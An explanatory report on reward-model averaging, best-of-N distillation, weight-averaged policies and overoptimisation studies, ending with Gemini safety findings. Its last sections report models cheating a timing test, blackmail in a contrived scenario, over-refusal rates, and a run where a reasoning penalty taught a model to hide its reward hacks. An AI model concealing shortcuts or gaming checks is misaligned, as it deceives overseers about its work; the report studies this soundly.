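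Suppose ten runs produce ten such networks, and only one learns a certain feature. The feature has a weight of 1 in both layers of that network and 0 in both layers of the other nine. A prediction ensemble averages the ten networks' scores, so the feature keeps a tenth of its influence. Weight averaging reduces the feature's weight to a tenth in each layer, and the network multiplies the two weights, so the feature keeps only a hundredth of its influence.

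In general, if a training run learns a feature with probability p, that feature keeps a fraction p of its influence in a large ensemble that averages predictions, and a fraction p² in a single model made by averaging the runs' weights.

| Probability that a run learns the feature | Influence in a prediction ensemble | Influence in a weight-averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

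The common feature has 9 times the influence of the rare one in the ensemble and 81 times in the averaged model. This would help if common features reflect real quality and rare ones mostly reflect noise, such as wording that happens to occur in a few mislabelled examples.

The derivation requires strong assumptions. Features must not overlap, and each run must learn each feature completely or not at all. Every input must show all the features with little noise, the output layer must have unlimited training data, and the number of runs must approach infinity. Under similar assumptions, a network with L layers would give p^L. Real reward models learn features to different degrees and spread them over many weights, so the formula illustrates a possible mechanism but does not predict the strength of the effect. The formula also describes networks that differ greatly from one another, while the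 earlier approximation requires them to be close. For the models in the experiments, the two methods gave similar but not identical results.

The same formula suggests a weakness in weight averaging, which gives a bias shared by every run more relative influence than a prediction ensemble does. Suppose 70% of runs learn to recognise a subtle factual error and all of them learn that raters like long answers. The factual feature has 0.7 times the influence of length in a prediction ensemble, but only 0.49 times in a weight-averaged model. Ramé and colleagues did not work out this case, but they acknowledged that WARM would probably reproduce a preference for length if every member had one.

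### What the WARM experiments measured

Ramé and colleagues also used the TL;DR dataset, which covers 123,000 Reddit posts, with summaries by variants of OpenAI's GPT-3. The reward models were PaLM-XXS and the policy was a somewhat larger PaLM-XS, both from Google's PaLM family.

To test memorisation, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the training examples. Weight-averaged pairs of reward models reproduced fewer of these wrong labels than prediction ensembles of the same pairs, but were also slightly less accurate on the correct training labels. On summaries from other policies, which none of the reward models had seen in training, weight averaging was more accurate. The theory predicts this pattern, but the advantage was small. For the pair the researchers plotted as their main example, all the accuracies on the new summaries were within about one percentage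 point of each other.

For reinforcement learning, the WARM researchers trained ten reward models and ranked them by their accuracy on 92,000 comparisons of new summaries. They then averaged the weights of the best two, the best six or all ten. A separate reward model, larger than the others and pretrained differently, scored the policy's answers during training. These scores rose and then collapsed in every case, but the collapse came later when WARM combined more models. Averaging ten models delayed it further than averaging six but didn't produce a better policy at the peak, possibly because the last four models were less accurate. WARM also had an advantage when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

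The main result compares two policies. The first trained for 3,500 steps with a reward model that averaged six sets of weights, and the second trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. The first policy's summaries won 79.4% of comparisons against the second's and 99.8% against those of the SFT model that both policies started from.

These figures are based on judgments from PaLM-L, a large language model, rather than from humans. PaLM-L supplied the preference labels for the reward models after generating written reasoning about each pair of summaries, and it also decided which policy won. The experiment therefore shows that WARM helped a policy write summaries that PaLM-L chose more often. If PaLM-L tended to choose needlessly long summaries, both the training and the final test would have favored them.

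This design has the advantage that the judge whose preferences define success can easily assess any new summary by the same standard. Ramé and colleagues also cited earlier research in which such labels worked about as well as human ones on this task. But swapping random labels imitates a tired rater who presses the wrong button, not a group of raters who all trust a confident tone, a habit that every reward model trained on their choices could learn. The experiments thus support WARM as a remedy for random errors in preference data but provide little evidence about systematic ones.

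The comparison with prediction ensembles is also incomplete. In reinforcement learning, the researchers tested only a two-member ensemble because larger ones took too much computation. WARM with two models did better in this fair comparison, but the experiment doesn't show whether six averaged models would beat an ensemble of six. Ramé and colleagues also found that the best KL penalty was weaker for WARM than for a single reward model, so comparing the two at the same penalty may overstate or understate the difference between them at their best.

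### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Subtracting points for long answers is an obvious remedy when all the members of an ensemble reward length, but it can have harmful side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a public reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. The answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and the model's accuracy fell on TriviaQA, which requires written answers to factual questions. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Confidence and accuracy did not shift when the model was trained without the length penalty, so the penalty had caused the change.

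A reward model may favour both longer and more confident answers because raters tended to choose them. If the reward is then corrected for length, the policy can still raise its score by sounding certain. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of comparisons can show whether a bias has disappeared or shifted to another property, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Evaluators have to measure several properties at once in what a policy writes after training on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift.

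The demonstration tested a penalty on a named feature, using one policy and one reward model. WARM does not target a particular feature, but it changes how much influence different features have and, according to its theory, favours those that every run learns. A policy that can no longer exploit one run's peculiarities may exploit these shared features instead. Ramé and colleagues examined trained policies, which meets part of the standard that Lamparth and colleagues propose. However, a win rate or an overall reward combines all the properties of a summary in one number, so it cannot reveal such a shift by itself.

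Another approach is to give the reward model information that raters' choices may not contain. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the user's prompt from an answer. An answer that closely addresses the request should make this easier, while padding and flattery should help little. The decoder was trained on four answers to each prompt so that it would rely on what they had in common. It ranked an original answer above a version rewritten in a different style 87.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at identifying which of two answers raters had preferred. This suggests that it measures something other than human preference.

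Lu and colleagues added the decoder's error as an extra term when training reward models based on Gemma 2. The 9-billion-parameter version's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The method has trouble with safety because a proper refusal contains little about the dangerous request and can look off-topic. The researchers therefore switched the extra term off when the decoder strongly favoured the answer that raters had rejected.

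### From the experiments to Gemma 3

The first version of *WARM* appeared on 22 January 2024, almost fourteen months before Google DeepMind released Gemma 3. Google DeepMind had time to change the method considerably, and it says only that it used an improved version.

| | WARM experiments | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | PaLM-L | human feedback data; share of labels from people not disclosed |
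| Task | summaries of Reddit posts | a general assistant, with other rewards for code and mathematics |
| Number of averaged reward models | 2, 6 or 10 | not disclosed |
| Size of the reward models | PaLM-XXS, smaller than the policy | not disclosed |
| Reinforcement learning method | a version of REINFORCE | improved versions of BOND and WARP |
| Comparison with a single reward model | 79.4% win rate | none published |

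Some of these differences could make averaging more useful. Human raters often disagree, and Ramé and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% from an OpenAI project. If much of that disagreement is random, human labels contain more noise for WARM to remove than labels from one language model that always applies the same instructions. A general assistant also answers a much wider range of requests than a summariser, so its reward model will more often score answers unlike its training data.

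Other differences could reduce the benefit. Reward hacking was less severe with larger reward models in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, which leaves less for averaging to correct. Some of Gemma 3's rewards also came from automatic checks, which averaging reward models does not affect. The 79.4% win rate therefore cannot be used to estimate WARM's contribution to Gemma 3. A closer estimate would require training the same Gemma policy twice, once with a single reward model and once with an averaged one, and having people compare the results.

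## Experiments on larger reward models and on limiting optimisation

Besides averaging reward models, Google has tried other ways to make rewards harder to exploit. It trained Gemma 2 with a reward model about ten times the size of the policy, and for Gemma 3 it listed two methods that change how the policy learns, BOND and WARP. Google did not publish a test of the larger reward model's effect, so the evidence on size comes mostly from researchers elsewhere. The evidence on BOND and WARP comes from Google DeepMind's own experiments with Gemma models.

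### How quality rises and then falls

Most later work builds on an experiment from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the true quality of answers changes as a policy learns to score highly under an imperfect reward model. Human judgments were too expensive at this scale, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

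The gold scores rose at first and later fell, while the proxy scores went on rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold scores well:

R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d), where d = √KL

R is the average gold score, set to zero for the starting policy, and KL is the divergence of the current policy from the starting one. Taking the square root makes d behave like a distance, because the divergence between two similar policies is approximately proportional to the square of the change in their weights, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains. The constants a and b differ between experiments. a sets how much quality the policy gains as it moves away from its start, and b sets how quickly those gains shrink and turn into losses.

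The slope of the curve is a − b − b × ln d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. The table uses a = 1 and two invented values of b.

| b | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Gold score at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a barely depended on its size. Reducing b by a quarter raises the peak by about 70% and lets the policy move more than twice as far before quality declines.

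Random errors alone would not explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score, but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" may no longer hold. On this reading, larger reward models extrapolate better to such answers.

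They repeated the experiment with a policy of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The larger policy gained less, since its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. This suggests that a reward model's own size matters more than its size relative to the policy. However, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

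Quality also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula fits policies trained directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging quality. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the logarithm in the formula.

### Newer comparisons of reward model size

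In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy using reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and sampled 4 or 16 answers to each prompt during training. The table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The policy averaged 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

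| Algorithm and answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO, 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model did better in every row of the table, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. But the smaller one did clearly better on AlignBench, a Chinese test of general chat from which the researchers had removed the reasoning questions. Hou and colleagues suggested that the larger model had fitted noise in the preference data.

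The reward models for mathematics and programming learned from labels that marked each answer as correct or incorrect, while those for chat learned from preferences, the kind of data that Google collects from raters. The result on AlignBench is therefore more relevant to human feedback than the gains on reasoning, although it comes from one benchmark and two reward models.

With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from reinforcement learning on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter policy. The reward model's smaller size relative to the larger policy could explain the drop, but so could that policy's better starting point, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Hou and colleagues also found smaller gains for larger policies when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, about 22 times the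 size of the smallest policy. They did not discuss whether that reward model helped the smallest policy more than the 32-billion-parameter one did.

The most recent study, from October 2026, covers generative reward models, which give a written verdict instead of a score. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained these judges at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used them to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, fitted to readers' votes on Reddit stories, labelled the smaller judges' training data and rated the policies. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The ratings below use the same scale as the Arena leaderboard, and each is the average of a policy's five best checkpoints.

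| Policy | Judge | Judge gives verdict only | Judge reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

With verdict-only judges, the 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as the judge grew larger than the policy. The policy trained with the 14-billion judge scored 163 points higher than the one trained with the 4-billion judge, which means the gold judge would prefer the higher-scoring policy's stories about 72% of the time. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the gains stopped once the judge reached 8 billion parameters.

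Doubling the size of the policy instead of the judge worked better with verdict-only judges (1,645 against 1,513) and worse with reasoning judges (1,402 against 1,488). A developer of small open models can't choose between the two on these results alone, because a larger policy costs more every time someone runs it.

Quality also declined sooner in larger policies. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. This suggests that developers should watch larger policies more closely. It does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured the peak by KL rather than by training steps.

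Raychev and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy on fixed examples poorly predicted how good a policy it would train. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge trained a stronger policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

These ratings depend heavily on the gold judge. At its peak, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the verdict-only judge of the same size began 94% of its stories with the same line, which a person reading several of them would probably dislike. A different language model compared stories from the two kinds of training and chose the verdict-only ones in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

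### What the evidence implies for a tenfold ratio

All three studies give some support to using a reward model larger than the policy, but none isolates the effect of making it ten times as large. The largest ratio of reward model size to policy size was 2.5 in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, 3.6 in the main comparison by Hou and colleagues, and 3.5 where Raychev and colleagues varied the judge and kept the policy fixed. Raychev and colleagues also paired a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, a ratio of nearly 7, but tried no other judge size with that policy.

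Raychev and colleagues fitted a line to their results in which each doubling of a verdict-only judge's size adds about 136 points. Going from equal size to ten times the size takes 3.3 doublings, so the line predicts a gain of about 450 points. That would be very large, but the prediction goes well beyond the tested ratios and rests on 16 policies, each trained once. The results on AlignBench and with reasoning judges are reasons to expect a smaller gain.

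A larger reward model isn't always necessary. When Asghari and colleagues cut the number of comparisons needed to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy by a factor of ten, they built their reward models on the same network as the policy.

By a common rule of thumb, processing or generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. For a policy with P parameters, generating a token, computing its probability under the starting model and updating the policy therefore take about 10P operations. The reward model then has to process the token as well.

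| Reward model | Scoring, per token | Total, per token |
|---|---|---|
| same size as the policy | 2P | 12P |
| ten times the policy | 20P | 30P |

A reward model ten times the policy's size thus multiplies the arithmetic by 2.5. Training time should grow by less because, according to *BOND*, generating answers is the main bottleneck. A reward model ten times the size of Gemma 2 27B would also need about 540 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, at two bytes per parameter. Fitting it to the preference data would take ten times as much computation as fitting one of the policy's size.

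Hou and colleagues called larger reward models cost-effective but published no compute figures. Their gains of 0.6 to 1.6 points came from a reward model that took 3.6 times as much computation to run.

### Best-of-N sampling

Even a large reward model has errors that a policy can exploit, so developers must also decide how hard to optimise. They usually control this with the weight of the KL penalty, which is difficult to set. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had about the same effect on gold scores as stopping training early, but warned that this could depend on their settings. In one series of experiments by Raychev and colleagues, cutting the weight from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so the stronger penalty had prevented much useful learning.

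Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers, does not use the penalty. It changes no weights, but each reply takes about N times as much computation.

The probability of returning a particular answer y follows from a short argument, if no two different answers have the same score. Let p≤(y) be the probability that a random answer from the model scores no higher than y, and p<(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N answers score no higher than y with probability p≤(y)^N. In some of these cases y itself does not appear, because all N answers score strictly lower, which happens with probability p<(y)^N. Subtracting these cases gives:

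P(best-of-N returns y) = p≤(y)^N − p<(y)^N

*BOND* expresses the same distribution as the model's original probability of writing y multiplied by p≤(y)^(N−1) and by a correction between 1 and N. The exponent N − 1 makes low-scoring answers rare very quickly as N grows, as in this example with three possible answers.

| Answer | One sample | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest score | 10% | 34% | 81% |
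| middle score | 40% | 59% | 19% |
| lowest score | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |

A second formula shows how far best-of-N moves from the original model:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This can be derived by ranking all possible answers by score and letting u be the share of answers that y beats. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N × u^(N−1). The KL is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N answers, or ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u), where the average of ln u is −1/N. The result assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice, which is reasonable for long answers.

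For N = 16, the KL is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. It grows slowly with N, reaching only about 10 for N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve R(d) = d × (a − b × d) to best-of-N results with N up to 1,000, and the curve correctly predicted the gold scores for N up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement, so the same KL does not mean the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

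### BOND

BOND (best-of-N distillation) trains a policy to sample from the best-of-N distribution while generating only one answer, which moves the extra computation from every use of the model to its training. *BOND* proves that this distribution also solves an ordinary RLHF problem with a KL penalty of weight 1/(N − 1). For long answers, the reward in that problem is essentially ln p≤(y), the logarithm of the share of answers that y equals or beats.

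This reward depends only on an answer's rank, so an answer with an absurdly high score of 20 gets no more reward than one that narrowly comes first. It also penalises bad answers more than it rewards excellent ones, since moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd increases the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. The BOND researchers conjectured that these properties make reward hacking less likely, but they did not test this with a gold model.

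Imitating the best of many answers directly would require writing many answers to every training prompt. BOND gets around this by repetition. Taking the best of two answers from a policy that already writes best-of-2 answers amounts to best-of-4, and ten such rounds amount to best-of-1,024. J-BOND, the practical version, makes this process continuous. At each step, it does the following for every prompt:

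1. The policy writes one answer. A second model, the anchor, writes two. The anchor's weights are a moving average of the policy's own earlier weights.
2. The policy learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers, as in supervised fine-tuning.
3. The policy's own answer receives a reward of −ln 16, or about −2.77, if it scores below both of the anchor's answers, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes losing answers less probable.
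4. A KL penalty holds the policy near the anchor, and the anchor moves a small fraction of the way towards the policy, 2% in the main experiments.

The value −ln 16, about −2.77, gives an answer of median quality the right reward on average. Such an answer is worse than both of the anchor's answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is about −0.69, which is ln 0.5. Steps 2 and 3 complement each other, and J-BOND gives them equal weight. Imitation alone spreads the policy over all the good answers and some mediocre ones, while reinforcement learning alone can narrow it to a few.

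The researchers compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Gemma 7B, running REINFORCE with four KL penalties from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL than REINFORCE did with any of these penalties. Its reward kept improving while its KL grew steadily, so they did not have to choose a penalty in advance. When they updated the anchor by copying the policy's weights every 50 steps instead of using a moving average, the reward rose just as fast, but the KL was much higher.

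In this comparison, the same reward model guided the training and scored the results, so the experiment shows more efficient optimisation but not necessarily better answers. The human comparisons of Gemma 1.1 with Mistral's model are more direct evidence of quality, but they included no REINFORCE version trained on the same data. With J-BOND, developers do not have to choose a fixed penalty, but they still have to decide when to stop training. Each further round corresponds to a larger N, and the researchers noted that too large an N eventually leads to over-optimisation.

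### WARP

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) addressed a related trade-off in limiting how far a policy moves from its starting point. A policy that moves far can forget skills from its initial training and exploit the reward model, but a penalty that ties it to a fixed start limits what it can learn. On Gemma 7B, the reward levelled off at −0.62 with a penalty of 0.1 and at −0.46 with a penalty of 0.01. Without a penalty, the policy reached a KL divergence of 200 after about 1,000 steps, largely by exploiting the reward model.

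WARP stands for weight averaged rewarded policies. It applies to policies the idea that WARM applies to reward models, and each round merges weights in three ways:

1. **Moving anchor.** Two policies start from the same weights and learn separately, seeing the prompts in different orders. For each one, the KL penalty measures the distance from a moving average of its own weights: anchor ← 0.99 × anchor + 0.01 × policy. The penalty therefore loosens gradually as the anchor follows the policy.
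2. **Spherical merging.** The researchers subtract the starting weights from each trained policy, which leaves the changes made by training, δ₁ and δ₂. They combine these changes along an arc instead of a straight line and add the result to the starting weights.
3. **Pulling back.** The new model is a mixture of the start and the merged policy: 0.7 × start + 0.3 × merged. It becomes the start of the next round.

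The arc matters because the two changes are almost perpendicular. Averaging two perpendicular changes of equal length gives one only 71% as long, which pulls the policy back towards its start. Spherical merging keeps the full length by using 0.71 × (δ₁ + δ₂). In the experiments, it consistently gave higher rewards than plain averaging, with a slightly higher KL.

Pulling back discards 70% of the change in weights, but the KL falls proportionally more than the reward. If the KL grows with the square of the change and the reward grows linearly, keeping 30% of the change leaves about 9% of the KL and 30% of the reward gain. This rough calculation is valid only for small changes, but Ramé and colleagues observed the same pattern. At every KL, the mixtures had higher rewards than the policies along the original training runs.

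The results were also compared with those of Mistral's models. The scores run from −1.5 to 1.5, and a positive score means the judge preferred the Gemma model's answers.

| Model | against Mixtral 8x7B | against Mistral 7B v2 | against Mistral 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| REINFORCE with moving anchor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
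| WARP, 1 round | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, 3 rounds | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, 5 rounds | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The fairest baseline is REINFORCE with a moving anchor, which used only the first of the three steps. Three rounds of WARP improved on this by 0.08 to 0.11, and two more rounds added nothing. Ramé and colleagues did not state who judged the answers, but they cited a paper on language models as judges, so the preferences were probably not human.

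The model trained with WARP also scored higher than Gemma 1.1 on all six automatic benchmarks, including the school mathematics test GSM8K (66.8 compared with 55.6) and the knowledge test MMLU (57.6 compared with 56.4). These differences are weaker evidence about the method, because the two models may have learned from different prompts and reward models.

The improvement takes three rounds of training, which total 46,000 steps over the two policies, about five times the 9,000 steps of a standard single run. The finished policy takes no more compute to run than any other Gemma 7B.

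Later research suggests that the third step does not suit every task. *CFA* (2026) reports an experiment with a small vision-language model trained to navigate. Mixing the model's weights from before and after this training reduced forgetting but lost much of the new skill, and the mixed model did more than 15 percentage points worse than one trained with a method that limited forgetting during training. The loss may be greater for a specific new skill than for a conversational style that the starting model can already partly produce.

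*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes another use for such mixtures, when developers collect new comparisons and train the policy again. Starting from a mixture of the SFT model and the latest policy is a compromise. Restarting from the SFT model alone loses earlier progress, while continuing from the latest policy may preserve flawed behaviour that the new reward model cannot correct.

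### Preferences that raters got wrong

All three methods still use the raters' choices as the goal, but each limits a different kind of failure. A larger reward model can reduce errors in predicting the labels, especially for unfamiliar answers. J-BOND prevents a few extreme scores from dominating training and makes the result less dependent on the choice of penalty. WARP reduces forgetting and drift, and merging probably weakens behaviours that developed in only one training run.

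Suppose a user asks when a treaty was signed, and 70% of raters prefer a confident answer with the wrong date to a hesitant one with the right date. The best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer about 0.85 higher. A larger reward model would only estimate this difference more accurately. If the starting model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, best-of-16 returns it 97% of the time, and BOND trains the policy to do the same. WARP trains both policies with the same reward model, so both learn to give the wrong answer more often, and merging them preserves this tendency. Moving the merged weights back towards the starting model may reduce it, but also weakens the good behaviour learned in training.

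Most of the experiments could not have revealed such a mistake. Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, and they named the mismatch between labels and what people want as their main limitation. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available to them, so they had no larger one to use as a gold model. They acknowledged that their reward model was accurate only near the starting policy and that WARP leaves other problems of RLHF unsolved.

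Correcting the date requires information that the original comparisons lack, such as a reliable source for raters to check. Once the right answer gets a higher reward, a larger reward model, BOND and WARP can all help the policy learn it.

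## What the finished models show

The experiments on WARM, BOND and WARP each changed one part of training and measured the effect. A finished Gemini or Gemma model combines dozens of such parts, and Google rarely publishes comparisons with a version that lacks one of them. The model's behavior therefore seldom shows whether human feedback caused it.

### Safety behaviour with and without reinforcement learning

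*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 update from Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, provides the most direct comparison for a recent Gemini model. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through initial training only and fine-tuned them on Gemini's SFT mixture. It then gave these SFT-only models and the production versions the same tests.

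| Test | What the model received | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | harmless prompts that look harmful | share refused |
| Unsafe answers | harmful prompts | share answered unsafely |
| Dilemmas | single prompts adapted from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic | share of "wrong" decisions; share of cases in which the model seemed aware of being tested |
| Timed coding | an algorithm to speed up, and a timing script that the model could not edit | share of attempts that cheated |
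| User prompts | 50,000 random prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, anonymised and stripped of personal information | how often various unwanted behaviours appeared in the reasoning and answers |

The team also used ODCV (outcome-driven constraint violations), a published benchmark in which an agent can reach its target by breaking a rule. Autoraters judged the dilemmas, the coding attempts and the answers to users' prompts.

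The post shows the results in a bar chart with 95% confidence intervals but does not give the values in its text. The team described the SFT-only and production models as "remarkably similar" on all the tests. It concluded that initial training and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning do not. The team had not expected this result. It warned against extending the claim to other companies' models and noted that future Gemini versions might differ.

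Reinforcement learning could have had a modest effect even though the bars are similar. For example, if the over-refusal test has 500 prompts and the SFT-only model refuses 10% of them, the 95% interval extends about 2.6 percentage points on either side. If reinforcement learning had lowered the rate to 7%, cutting wrongful refusals by nearly a third, the two models' intervals would still overlap.

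With 50,000 prompts, sampling error is about a tenth as large, but the autoraters introduce another source of error. The team thought many of the cases the autoraters flagged were probably false alarms. Suppose an unwanted behaviour occurs in 0.5% of the SFT-only model's answers and 0.25% of the production model's. If the autorater catches every real case but also flags 2% of the other answers, the measured rates are about 2.5% and 2.2%. The measured rate would fall by only about a tenth even though reinforcement learning had halved the behaviour.

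The comparison also covers everything Google does after SFT, and human feedback is only one part of that. Rewards from tests, judges and a reward model all contribute to the difference between the two versions, and their effects can cancel out. On the timed coding task, for instance, training on unit tests might raise the rate of cheating from 10% to 15% while human and critic feedback brings it back down to 10%. The two bars would then match even though human feedback had reduced cheating. To separate these causes, the team would have to train a third version with reinforcement learning but without the reward model.

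Human judgments may also have entered through SFT itself. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, discusses removing bad "rollouts" from the SFT data. A rollout is an answer or a series of actions produced by a model, so Gemini's recent SFT mixture evidently contains model-written examples, as Gemini 1.0's did. If an earlier Gemini trained with RLHF wrote some of them, they can pass on raters' preferences, much as a teacher model can in distillation. The study is therefore good evidence about the stage at which Gemini acquires its safety behaviour, but much weaker evidence about whether that behaviour goes back to people's judgments.

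One reader of the first post asked how much of the effect comes from SFT and how much from initial training. The published comparison cannot separate the two effects because both models had gone through both stages. Another suggested that Google might simply be bad at reinforcement learning for safety. If so, the finding would reflect Google's practice rather than a general weakness of the method. A third asked whether the team had used exactly the same data and settings as those used for the production models.

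The result is still hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Google's model cards. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback among its safety measures, but for its close successor, 3.1 Pro, all the training after SFT made little net difference on these tests. Google reported using more computing power for reinforcement learning in Gemini 2.5, but that may have gone mostly into reasoning and programming. None of the tests measured whether people preferred the answers, so the study does not conflict with the gain from RLHF that raters found in Gemini 1.0's answers about images.

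The team described SFT as a "high leverage" place to intervene and planned to do so. In its follow-up, it found that deleting examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly, and it examined seven hypotheses about why. It studied three traits, which it called "hereditary", that SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. If a trait persists after this filtering, people who review training examples one at a time may not be able to remove it.

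Outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison on Gemma. Google publishes Gemma weights from before and after post-training, but not an SFT-only version or the SFT data. So researchers can measure how much post-training as a whole changed the model, but not how much of the change came from reinforcement learning.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In a second case from 2026, a reward taught a model to conceal what it was doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

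Google gives the details in its safety and security report on Argon, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures. The run was small and "not part of any production model", so it does not show how Google trained Argon or any other Gemini model that people use.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | 61% less frequent |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | 26% more frequent |
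| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first figure looks like a success only when viewed without the other two. It counts incriminating words, and the number of hacks the model openly discussed probably fell much less. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions did. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned 89. At the end there would be 126, and it would mention about 80. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen by only a tenth, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Part of the drop in incriminating words could come from the model discussing each hack more briefly or vaguely.

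In a simple example of how such a reward goes wrong, a program earns 1 point for passing its tests and loses 0.8 if a grader detects a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The grader detects 90% of shortcuts when it can read reasoning that mentions them, and 30% when the only evidence is in the code. The table shows the average reward for each behaviour.

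| Behaviour | Grader reads reasoning and code | Grader reads only code |
|---|---|---|
| honest attempt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| shortcut, not mentioned | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The policy gets the most reward by taking a shortcut and not mentioning it when the grader reads the reasoning. Hiding the shortcut has no advantage if the grader reads only the code. Shortcuts still get more reward than honest attempts in that case, but the developers can find them by reading the reasoning. The remedy is to check the code better. If the grader could detect 90% of shortcuts from the code alone, shortcuts would average a reward of 0.28 whether or not the policy mentioned them, and the honest attempt would get the most reward.

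The fault in this example is what the developers penalise. The grader never flags an honest program, and replacing the grader with a more careful one, or with a person, would not remove the incentive to keep quiet. Human raters who made no mistakes could create the same incentive. If they marked down every answer whose reasoning admitted to a guess, the policy could learn to guess without admitting it.

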